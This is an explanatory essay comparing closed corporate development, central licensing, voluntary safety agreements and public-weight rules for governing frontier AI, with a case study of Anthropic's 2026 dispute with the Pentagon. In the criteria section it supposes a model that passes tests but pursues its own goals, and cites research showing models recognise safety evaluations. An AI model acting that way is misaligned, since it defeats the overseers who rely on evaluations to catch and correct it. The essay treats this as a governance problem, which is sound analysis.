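# Comparing closed corporate development, central licensing, voluntary safety agreements and public-weight requirements as ways to govern advanced AI

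## The four regimes and what each one requires

The governance of advanced AI consists of the laws, promises and private decisions that determine who may build and use the most capable AI systems, and who can stop them. Most proposals combine elements of four arrangements. Under closed corporate development, the company that builds a system keeps and controls it. Central licensing makes it illegal to build or release such a system without a permit from a public authority. Under a voluntary safety agreement, developers promise to take precautions that the law doesn't require. A public-weight requirement makes developers publish a system's weights, so that anyone with enough computing power can run it.

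How much each arrangement can achieve depends on how companies build these systems and put them to use.

### From computing power to weights

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Its developer starts with a neural network, a very long calculation whose output depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program runs data (mostly text, computer code and images) through the network, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Further rounds of training reward the network for following instructions and finishing tasks correctly. The final numbers are called the weights, and they hold nearly everything the model has learned.

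The developer then tests the model for danger and ability, and its staff usually use it inside the company before any customer does. A rule that applies only on release does not cover this internal stage. In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined a coalition calling for more examination of models before deployment "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026).

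A company can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software use the model. The company can then monitor the requests, refuse a customer, change the model or switch it off. Or it can put the weights online for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight whether or not the company also publishes its code and training data. Other arrangements fall between these two. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) describes staged release, in which a developer starts with a small circle of users and widens it in steps, and structured access, which gives outsiders particular abilities for particular purposes.

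Anyone with the weights and the hardware can run the model without permission, retrain it on new material (called fine-tuning) and pass it on. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards at little cost, that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident, and that no developer can recall a model once it is public. Terms of use give developers much less control than keeping the weights private. The paper cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models although Meta's terms prohibited it.

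Even when a model's weights are public, hardware limits who can run it. Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). The most capable open models can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity (Webster, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). So when a frontier model is published, governments, cloud companies and well-funded criminals can all use it more or less at once, but an individual at home gets much less out of it, at least without renting machines.

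What counts as "frontier" also changes over time, which makes laws harder to draft. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used a threshold of ten billion parameters in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report. Kimi K3 is 280 times that size. The agency noted that people were already making sexual images of children with models well below the threshold, so size was a poor guide to some harms.

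### Closed corporate development

In its pure form, closed corporate development imposes no duty specific to AI. The company keeps the weights and decides whether to train a model, how hard to test it, and when to sell or withdraw it. Ordinary law still applies. Bateman and colleagues observed that privacy and consumer-protection rules, and the prospect of lawsuits over injury or copyright, had affected release decisions, although companies weighed these factors internally and largely in private. The regime leaves open most of what a worried outsider would want to know, including how much danger is too much, who is told about a bad test result, and what happens to the current policy when the management changes.

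"Closed" refers only to the model's weights. A closed model may have hundreds of millions of users, and its developer may publish long reports about it. The law doesn't have to require companies to keep weights private. The same legal freedom lets them withhold their weights or publish them, as Meta did with its Llama models. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, sees concentration as the main danger of closed models, because a small number of firms then decide who gets access, at what price, and whose values go into the product.

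### Central licensing

Under central licensing, a developer must apply to an authority, supply evidence and wait for a permit, and it breaks the law if it goes ahead without one. It may then do what the permit covers, subject to any conditions attached. (This kind of licence is separate from the copyright licence under which a company distributes software or weights.) The duty to apply could begin before training, before internal use or only before release. Licensing regimes could also differ on whether the developer must prove that the system is safe or the authority must prove that it is dangerous. A developer might prove safety through a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

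Licensing and openness are compatible in principle, since an authority could license the publication of weights, but the license conditions may still rule publication out. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have imposed safety certifications tied to monitoring and to duties after release. Developers of open-weight frontier models could not have met these requirements because they cannot patch or withdraw copies on other people's machines.

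A developer who needs a licence must wait for the authority to act, whereas one who only has to register can file its details and proceed. The two can be hard to distinguish in practice. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on a list of AI technologies. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a Xinhua report, relays the ministry's explanation that open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, in most cases as soon as the exporter files. Such a licence works like registration as long as the ministry keeps granting it, but the ministry could later tighten the terms without building a new system.

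An audit produces findings but doesn't decide whether a model can be released. Unless another rule attaches a consequence, a developer may read a damning report and release the model anyway, which is presumably why the ARI coalition asked the Senate for binding government-set standards as well as compulsory independent audits. Liability applies later, when a court makes the developer pay if harm follows and a victim can prove the cause. That may well deter a solvent and careful company, but it does much less to prevent a harm that would cost more than the company is worth.

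### Voluntary safety agreements

A voluntary safety agreement is a public promise that no law requires a developer to make or keep. A company can make one alone, jointly with its rivals, or with a government. A company acting alone usually publishes a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it says it will apply. The company can revise the promise, interpret it loosely or drop it, though it will lose some reputation, customers or political goodwill. Such promises often don't specify who checks compliance, what counts as a breach, or whether the commitment still holds when a competitor has made none.

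Governments can also be party to voluntary agreements. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, describes a June 2026 US scheme under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly rules out reading the scheme as authority for compulsory licensing.

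Unlike a voluntary safety commitment, a contract gives a particular party the right to enforce it in court. If a developer contracts to give an outside evaluator access to its models and then cuts off that access, the evaluator can sue. The public has no comparable claim against a company that abandons its safety framework. A company that makes a false statement about safety may break consumer-protection law, but the offence is the deception, and releasing the model remains lawful.

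Özcan and colleagues describe the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a voluntary guideline that helps developers comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Signing is optional, but the Act imposes the underlying duties, and a developer that doesn't sign must comply in some other way. Good behaviour under the code therefore doesn't prove that voluntary promises work, because it is at least partly an effect of the law.

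### Public-weight requirements

A public-weight requirement obliges developers to post their models' weights for download. Anyone may then run and alter them, and the developer may still sell access to a copy on its own servers. In its pure form, the requirement includes no duty to test a model and gives no authority the power to block it. Drafters must also decide which models the requirement covers, what terms of use a developer may attach, and when the weights must be published. If the duty begins with commercial release, a company can avoid it by keeping its best model in-house, but if it begins when training ends, the company must publish even a model it has judged too dangerous to sell.

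Most open-weight policy allows developers to publish model weights but does not require them to. When Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies signed an open letter in 2026 warning Washington against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, they were defending a freedom that companies can choose not to use. The options that NTIA set out in 2024 range from prohibiting wide distribution, through monitoring, to promoting openness with subsidies, procurement rules and regulatory support, but they do not include compulsory publication.

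Full open source goes beyond weights. Landay's standard includes the code, the tooling, and either the training data or an auditable account of it. Without these, an outsider can run a model but cannot reproduce it or trace its behaviour back to its training data. Landay calls releasing weights alone "open distribution". Bateman and colleagues add that open-source software carries a licence permitting nearly any use, a condition many open models do not meet.

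Requiring publication has far fewer advocates than protecting the freedom to publish. Even Landay, who wants far more openness than companies now offer, looks to universities to build fully open systems. The evidence on open-weight models also comes from those that developers chose to release, presumably after judging the risk acceptable. It may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if the law required developers to release every frontier model.

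### Where the United States, the European Union and China stand

No major jurisdiction applies any of these regimes in pure form. In the United States, as of early December 2026, no federal statute requires a permit for a frontier model, though bills before Congress would let a regulator block dangerous ones. Three states have passed transparency and incident-reporting laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) surveys. Even so, Stanford HAI reports that the administration has required advance notice of new releases and, in one case, forced Anthropic to take two models offline under an export-control order. Hashim, Irwin and Ford remark in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that one of the bills, which would create a full licensing regime, amounts to "formalizing" the administration's current approach.

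The European Union imposes binding duties on AI providers but does not require a general permit. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

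China encourages open weights but keeps the means to stop their release. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes an interim duty, in force since 16 October, to register certain transfers of technology abroad. It also describes draft controls that would cover 23 AI technologies but exempt access through APIs and apps. According to a state-affiliated account quoted in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax have already completed registration and obtained the right to release open models. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

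### What a comparison has to answer

These mixtures make a regime's name an unreliable guide to how it works. A scheme can be voluntary on paper while officials can still take a model offline by other means, so a comparison has to cover who can actually start, change or stop a model. It also has to cover which precautions would survive competition. If a precaution is expensive or puts a developer's lead at risk, the developer may drop it once a rival skips it. Finally, the comparison needs a standard for what makes one regime better than another, because someone who mainly fears the misuse of published weights and someone who mainly fears the power of a few companies could agree on all these facts and still rank the four regimes in opposite orders.

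## Working out who holds control

People often ask who controls a company's AI as if one answer would do. A developer may have sole say over training a model and no say at all over a copy that a customer has installed, so it is better to take the decisions one at a time. A decision right is the power to settle one question about a model, and seven of them cover most of what matters:

- Start training: commit the chips, data and money to a new model.
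- Inspect: test the model, and see the results and the records of its use.
- Release: let people use it, beginning with the developer's own staff, or publish its weights.
- Set conditions of use: decide who may use it and for what.
- Modify: retrain it, add or remove safeguards, or replace it with a new version.
- Withdraw: take it out of service, including in an emergency.
- Take the profit: keep the income it earns.

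Profit is on the list because whoever earns money from a release has a reason to push for it and to lobby against anyone who can stop it.

Working out who controls each right means asking who can exercise it alone, who can block it, and who decides when laws, contracts and promises don't cover the case. The answers should name an office or a person, because "the government" could mean a minister who can act the same day or a legislature that needs a year. They should also specify which copy of the model is meant, since a developer can take a model off its own servers in minutes but cannot retrieve weights that somebody has downloaded.

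### When the rules run out

The question about uncovered cases comes from the economics of the firm. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), started from the fact that no contract can list everything that might happen. They treated ownership of an asset as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, which they called residual control. Suppose two firms depend on each other and both invest before they know what will happen. If something comes up that the contract doesn't mention, they have to bargain. The firm that owns the asset can refuse to let the other use it until they agree, so it gets the better deal. The other firm expects this and invests less from the start.

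Hart and John Moore extended the argument to people in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). An owner can shut others out of an asset, so anyone whose work depends on it has a reason to do what the owner wants. A researcher whose work requires a frontier model's weights has the same reason to do what the company holding them wants.

Residual control matters a great deal in AI because the technology keeps producing cases that the people writing the rules didn't foresee. Two permits could require the same tests, for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and still give control to different parties when a model turns out to be dangerous in some third way. The developer decides what happens next if it may do anything the permit doesn't forbid, while the authority decides if the developer may do only what the permit expressly allows.

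Grossman, Hart and Moore studied which allocation of ownership leads to the most valuable investments. Their models help to predict who will have bargaining power over an AI system, but a party that invests well may still be a bad choice to hold a dangerous system.

### Counting vetoes

The political scientist George Tsebelis, in *Veto Players* (2002), defined a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Adding veto players makes change harder, or at least no easier, and the effect is greater the further apart their preferences are. A veto player who always wants the same thing as another has no additional effect. A safety board whose members the chief executive picks and can dismiss may therefore do little to constrain the company, whatever formal powers its charter gives it.

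The voting rule affects who controls a model's release. Suppose the developer's board, a state regulator and an independent safety panel each vote yes or no, which gives eight possible combinations of votes. If approval must be unanimous, only one combination allows the release, and any body can block it alone. If two yes votes are enough, four combinations allow it, and any two bodies can approve or block it together, but no body can do either alone.

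Suppose three bodies review a bad release, and pressure or error gives each an independent 10% chance of approving it. If one body decided alone, the release would go through 10% of the time. If at least two of the three had to approve, the chance would be 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If all three had to approve, it would be 0.1³, or 0.1%.

Now suppose the model is already in use, something goes wrong, and the same bodies must agree to switch it off. All three favour doing so, but the board needs 2 hours to meet and decide, the regulator 8 and the panel 60.

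| Votes needed | Combinations that pass | Can one body act alone? | Can one body block alone? | Chance of approving the bad release | Time to an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 7 of 8 | Yes | No | 27.1% | 2 hours |
| Two of three | 4 of 8 | No | No | 2.8% | 8 hours |
| All three | 1 of 8 | No | Yes | 0.1% | 60 hours |

Requiring every body to agree gives the best protection against a bad release, but it is also the slowest way to stop a model. If one body refuses or cannot be reached, the model is never stopped. A veto preserves the status quo, so an unreleased model stays on the developer's servers and a released model keeps running.

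A scheme can avoid this by requiring unanimity to release a model but letting any single body order a stop. However, one body can then stop a harmless model by mistake, or threaten to stop it to win some other argument. A rule that a stop lapses unless a second body confirms it within three days would limit the damage.

These percentages depend on the three bodies making their mistakes independently. If one minister appoints both the regulator and the panel, or if all three bodies rely on the developer's own test report, they will tend to make the same mistakes. If they always vote alike, the chance of approving the bad release goes back to 10% under every rule in the table.

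### Paper rights and effective control

A right to decide may give its holder very little control in practice. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described how a superior who has the final say but knows less than a subordinate often approves whatever the subordinate proposes. A regulator with a formal veto is in much the same position if it sees only a developer's summary of tests the developer ran itself, because the developer then decides what information the regulator has.

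Effective control over a frontier model requires chips, skilled staff and security, as well as information. A state that seizes a model's weights can't run them at scale without suitable hardware, and it can't retrain the model well if the engineers resign. A developer with poor security may have its weights stolen, and its right to withhold them then has little effect. Nobel and colleagues describe AI as a stack of components, from computing power to human labour, and parties with competing interests control different parts of it. For example, a chip supplier may be able to prevent the next training run even if it has no vote on releases.

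People who build products on top of a model also hold some of the control. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the website software Drupal, gives the example of a coding agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks. The model may generate a database command, but whether it runs depends on the tools and permissions that people have given the agent, and on the access rules of the computer and the database. The essay concludes that each actor should answer for the decisions it controls, but concedes that for a model capable of catastrophic harm, publishing the weights could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control.

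### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the developer Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, fought over who could set the conditions for using Anthropic's Claude models. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

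Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, but argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. The company also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic's claim to a right to choose the terms on which it sells conflicted with the Pentagon's claim to a right to decide every lawful use of what it buys.

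The court's account of the technology makes it possible to fill in most of the answers:

| Decision | Who can do it alone | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Start training | Anthropic | Nobody under the contract |
| Inspect | The Pentagon and cloud providers, once they have a version to test | Anthropic, by not supplying one |
| Release to the military | Nobody | Anthropic or the Pentagon |
| Set conditions of use | Nobody, since both must sign | Anthropic or the Pentagon |
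| Modify | Anthropic, by training a replacement | The Pentagon, by not installing it |
| Withdraw the installed copy | The Pentagon | Nobody |
| Take the profit | Anthropic, while the contract lasts | The Pentagon, by ending the contract |

Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter an installed model or shut it down. Its "veto" over the day-to-day use of Claude rested only on the two contractual prohibitions, which it had no technical means to enforce. If the Pentagon had ignored them, Anthropic might never have found out.

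It was less clear who would decide the uncovered cases. Under "all lawful uses", the Pentagon would decide them, and its own lawyers would presumably be the first to judge what is lawful. Outside the two prohibited fields, Anthropic's terms also left most such cases to the Pentagon. But Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, recalled a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders expected officials to call the company in real time for any exception. If his account is right, Anthropic wanted to make the final decision in situations nobody had planned for, and the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to object.

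On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

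That designation was narrower than the announcement. Government lawyers told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They also conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for the wider boycott.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which sent the dispute to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on nearly all its claims. The older statute, section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that it covers covert acts, not open insistence on a contract term. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The Pentagon remained free to choose another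 supplier.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September under a broader 2018 procurement law. The majority held that the law doesn't require a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, reports that the judges took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". Anthropic had argued that it had no remote kill switch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reply that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use systems "trapped in amber".

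The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, and the D.C. majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition, but they disagree about why the government acted. Lin found that the government was punishing criticism, whereas the D.C. majority found that the government excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

The D.C. majority is right about who controls training, since owning today's copy of Claude doesn't give the Pentagon any say over how Anthropic trains the next one. But the same is true of every supplier that trains its own models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in Washington, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking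 for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed the matter as ongoing in November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The designation under the 2018 law stands unless the full court intervenes, but Lin has struck down the one under section 3252.

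Anthropic has therefore kept its right to refuse terms, but it lost its place in the Pentagon's supply chain by using it. It told the California court that the government's measures, if they took full effect, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller developer might not have been able to refuse. The government was also in a somewhat awkward position, because in April, while the litigation went on, senior White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on Anthropic's new Mythos model.

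### Common mistakes

Control lies with whoever makes the decisions, who may not be the owners. Giving the public half the shares in a developer doesn't determine who approves a release, because shareholders normally elect directors and leave such decisions to them. A developer may also lack control over copies of its own model, as when Anthropic could not switch off the military's copy of Claude.

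Access to a model also does not necessarily bring control over its release or future development. The voluntary American scheme of June 2026 lets officials look for dangers in a model early, but does not let them block its release. Someone who downloads a model's weights controls that copy, but has no say in whether the developer trains a successor or what the successor is taught.

The most serious omission is probably the power to change the rules. Anthropic's two prohibitions were already in place when the Pentagon cleared the company for secret work, and when it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", and terms the department had accepted became grounds for exclusion. Anyone assessing a proposal should therefore ask the same three questions about the power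 to amend it, whether it is a statute, a standard contract or a company's safety framework. They should also check whether anyone can punish the holder of a right for using it. The D.C. Circuit reads the 2018 procurement law as letting the secretary exclude a supplier for insisting on limits to autonomous weapons or surveillance, although the law has no clause on either.

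## Choosing the criteria for a fair comparison

It is safest to decide what counts as a good result before scoring any of the four regimes. Otherwise, someone who knows that their favourite regime is hard to enforce can leave enforcement off the list of criteria, or give it little weight, without quite noticing. The choice of evidence can be biased in the same way. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) requires evaluators to list every law and policy they will count, with a cut-off date, before they give any score, so nobody can add a flattering document after seeing a weak result.

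No existing list of criteria fits all four regimes. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard even for the narrower question of when a developer should publish an advanced model's weights. But several authors have listed criteria for related questions, and together their lists cover most of what a comparison needs.

### What the published lists cover

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, considered how policy should change if AI far beyond human ability were likely to arrive this century. They did not try to settle which values are right. Whether people care a lot or a little about economic equality, they can ask if such AI gives them reason to care more than they do now. The paper calls this a "vector field" approach because it gives a direction of change from many starting points. It produced twelve desiderata, or desirable qualities, under four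 headings:

- Efficiency: progress towards safe and useful AI, safety techniques that don't cost too much, a way to stabilise the world if a catastrophic failure of coordination is coming, and little turbulence.
- Allocation: some benefit for everyone exposed to the risk, support for widely shared values that would cost a rich world almost nothing, and enough continuity to avoid needless concentration of wealth and power.
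- Population: no mistreatment of digital minds that can suffer, and coordinated decisions about creating new beings.
- Process: wisdom and technical understanding, quick decisions, and laws and norms that can adapt.

The list of twelve items is not presented as complete. Its main gap for comparing regimes is that no item covers whether anyone could detect and punish a breach of the rules. Legitimacy, consent and accountability are also missing from the list, though the discussion mentions them as principles that advanced AI might undermine. Two of the items also conflict, because stabilising the world might require one body with overwhelming control, which is the sort of concentration that the continuity item is supposed to prevent.

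Political theory supplies many of the missing criteria. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates arrangements on six dimensions. Legitimacy requires public justifications that the people bound by a decision could reasonably accept. Accountability requires an independent body that can see what is going on, demand reasons and impose consequences. Corrigibility means someone outside can correct or stop the AI system, and non-domination means the people affected can effectively contest decisions. Subsidiarity places authority at the lowest level where it works. Resilience means one failure doesn't bring down the whole arrangement.

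Rost asked the same six questions about six cases and rated each answer strong, adequate, strained or failing. The cases are risk-scoring tools in US criminal sentencing, the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices that use AI, the EU AI Act, international nuclear inspections (which some people propose as a model for AI), the UK's AI Security Institute, and frontier developers' voluntary commitments.

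| Dimension | Sentencing tools | FDA devices | EU AI Act | Nuclear inspections | UK institute | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
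| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

Voluntary commitments do worst, with four failures and no rating above "strained". Rost attributes this to developers writing the standards, testing their own models and interpreting the results, which leaves nobody outside with the standing to object. The FDA, which must authorise a device before anyone can sell it, does best. This doesn't show that a licence would work as well for frontier models, because most of the devices are narrow systems that FDA reviewers can still assess, while the voluntary commitments cover the most capable models. Rost acknowledges that six cases can't separate the effect of weak institutions from the effect of very capable AI.

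One person also gave all 36 ratings, and the corrigibility row shows how much a rating can depend on the reviewer's judgment. The UK institute fails because it can't compel a developer to do anything. The voluntary commitments don't let outsiders compel a developer either, but they get a better rating because developers can correct their own models. Rost concedes that another reviewer could reasonably have marked the commitments as failing. The sample has no open-weight case, and none of the six questions covers how likely a catastrophe is or who benefits from AI.

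Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, focuses more on ownership and feasibility. He proposes that companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI capable enough to transform the whole economy, under government rules and with shares open to investors worldwide. He compares this with a US government project like the Manhattan Project, an international laboratory like CERN, and a body like Intelsat, the satellite consortium in which countries' votes depended largely on their investment and use. He asks, among other things, whether today's power-holders would accept the model, how soon it could start, how well it would keep secrets, and how widely it would spread money and influence.

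Bostrom measures the spread of ownership with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. For a US national project it would be about 0.96 even if all Americans had equal stakes, because the other 95.8% of the world's population would have none. But votes can be far more concentrated than shares. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry 1,000 votes and the rest carry one. If the 1,000-vote shares made up 1% of the total, their holders would cast 91% of the votes.

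Bostrom calls ownership only half of the picture and does not cover the other half, the rules that governments impose on the sector. His comparison therefore can't show how much difference a licence would make. The comparison, which he describes as brief and tentative remarks, also mostly lists the advantages of his own model.

Other frameworks describe regimes without ranking them. *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) places AI governance on five scales, such as centralised to decentralised and private leadership to shared control, and lists benefits and drawbacks for both ends of each. These scales help to describe a regime, but they are poor criteria because awarding points for decentralisation, for example, would reward a design feature before anyone had shown that it does any good.

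### A working list

The criteria below combine the dangers that worry people most with the conditions a regime must meet to address them. They leave out the welfare of digital minds, which matters a great deal on some views but doesn't obviously distinguish these four regimes.

| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| Prevention of catastrophic misuse | Take a model that could help someone kill thousands of people. How many outsiders could use that ability within a year, by download, by theft or by getting round the safeguards? |
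| Prevention of loss of control over AI | Suppose a model behaves well in tests but pursues goals of its own in use. Who would notice, and could they stop it in time? |
| Prevention of concentrated power | What is the smallest group that could use the most capable models against everyone else, and who could stop it? |
| Resistance to competitive pressure | If a rival skips a precaution and gains six months, what would make a developer keep it anyway? |
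| Enforceability | Can someone detect a breach and impose a penalty larger than the gain from it? |
| Reversibility of mistakes | If a decision proves wrong after a year, how much of the effect can anyone undo, and how fast? |
| Legitimacy | Did the people who bear the risk have a say in the rules, and can they challenge a decision? |
| Spread of benefits | Who can use the models and who gets the income, including in countries that have no developer? |
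| Feasibility in the time available | Would the people who can block the regime accept it, and could it start work before the models it should govern exist? |

The test for loss of control starts with a model that has passed its safety evaluations, because a pass proves less than it seems to. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised safety evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy, and points out that an evaluation can prove the presence of an ability but not its absence. A regime that relies on a single examination before release therefore shouldn't get full marks, however strict the examiner is.

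The test for concentrated power applies to governments as well as companies. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defines misuse to include a project's own operators using AI to manipulate people or erode democracy. In this list, such abuse by operators counts as concentrated power, and misuse refers to abuse by outsiders.

Prabhakar and colleagues score legal force separately from detail because voluntary guidance can describe a practice more precisely than a statute does and still carry no penalty. Their test of enforceability covers a rule's legal status, the means of detecting violations, corrective action, sanctions and routes for review.

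The case for spreading benefits rests partly on who bears the risk. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share the danger from superintelligence, and so has a fair claim to some of the gains. Wide share ownership wouldn't do much for her unless somebody bought shares for her. The writer Wei Dai also objects that Bostrom's investment model would reward laboratory leaders and early investors for increasing the risk.

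Feasibility works better as a probability than as another score, because a regime that nobody adopts has no benefits. Suppose a regime would be worth 80 points if it came into force, but has only a 25% chance of doing so in time, and the status quo is worth 40. Trying for it is then worth 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40, or 50 points. Trying for a more modest regime, worth 55 points and with a 90% chance, is worth 53.5. Even this calculation overvalues the ambitious regime if a failed attempt would leave something worse than the status quo, such as an agency with legal duties and no staff.

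### Floors and weighted sums

Once the scores exist, someone has to combine them. A weighted sum multiplies each score by the importance of its criterion and adds up the results, so a very good score in one place can make up for a bad one elsewhere. A floor is a minimum score that an option must reach to be considered at all. The choice between these methods can change the winner. Here are two imaginary options, scored from 0 to 10 on three of the criteria:

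| | Weight | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention of catastrophic misuse | 40% | 2 | 6 |
| Legitimacy | 30% | 9 | 6 |
| Spread of benefits | 30% | 9 | 5 |
| Weighted sum | | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Reaches a floor of 4 on misuse? | | No | Yes |

Option A wins on the weighted sum, even though misuse has the largest weight. If options must score at least 4 on misuse, A is eliminated and B wins. B also wins on the weighted sum if the weight on misuse exceeds about 47% and the other two criteria keep equal weights.

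Floors make most sense where extra success in one place can't compensate for failure in another. Bostrom and colleagues point out that most people would rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives, although the expected amount of power is the same. Similarly, they argue that if AI makes some states or people enormously rich, whether they give anything away matters more than whether they give 1% or 10%.

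Floors make small differences decisive. With a floor of 4, an option scoring 3.9 on misuse would be eliminated and one scoring 4.1 would pass, although nobody can measure these things to a tenth of a point. A floor of 7 would eliminate both A and B. It therefore seems best to set only a few floors, reserve them for irreparable failures, and use a weighted sum to compare the options that pass. The assessor should also decide in advance what to do if no option passes.

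Belfield, for example, ranked three ways to organise frontier development from 1 (best) to 3 on seven properties: legitimate, secure, safe, non-adversarial, peaceful, not prone to misuse, and feasible. He didn't add up the ranks, but the totals are 10 for a joint project of the United States and its allies, 16 for a national project and 16 for private companies. The allied project has by far the best total but ranks last on feasibility. A minimum standard for feasibility might exclude it, leaving the other two tied. Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps, so third place on feasibility could mean slightly harder to set up or practically impossible.

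### Average results, bad cases and real institutions

A regime can do well on average and still carry a small risk of disaster. Suppose one option always causes 10 units of harm, while another causes none 99 times in 100 and 500 units the other time. The second averages 5 units, so it is better on expected harm but far worse in the worst case. If the chance of disaster were above 2%, it would be worse on both measures.

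Comparing regimes on, say, the worst 1% of cases is more useful than comparing them on the single worst case, because every regime could conceivably end in extinction or permanent tyranny, and then they would all tie. There is no record from which to calculate the probabilities, so an assessor has to state a guess and show whether the ranking would change if the guess were wrong.

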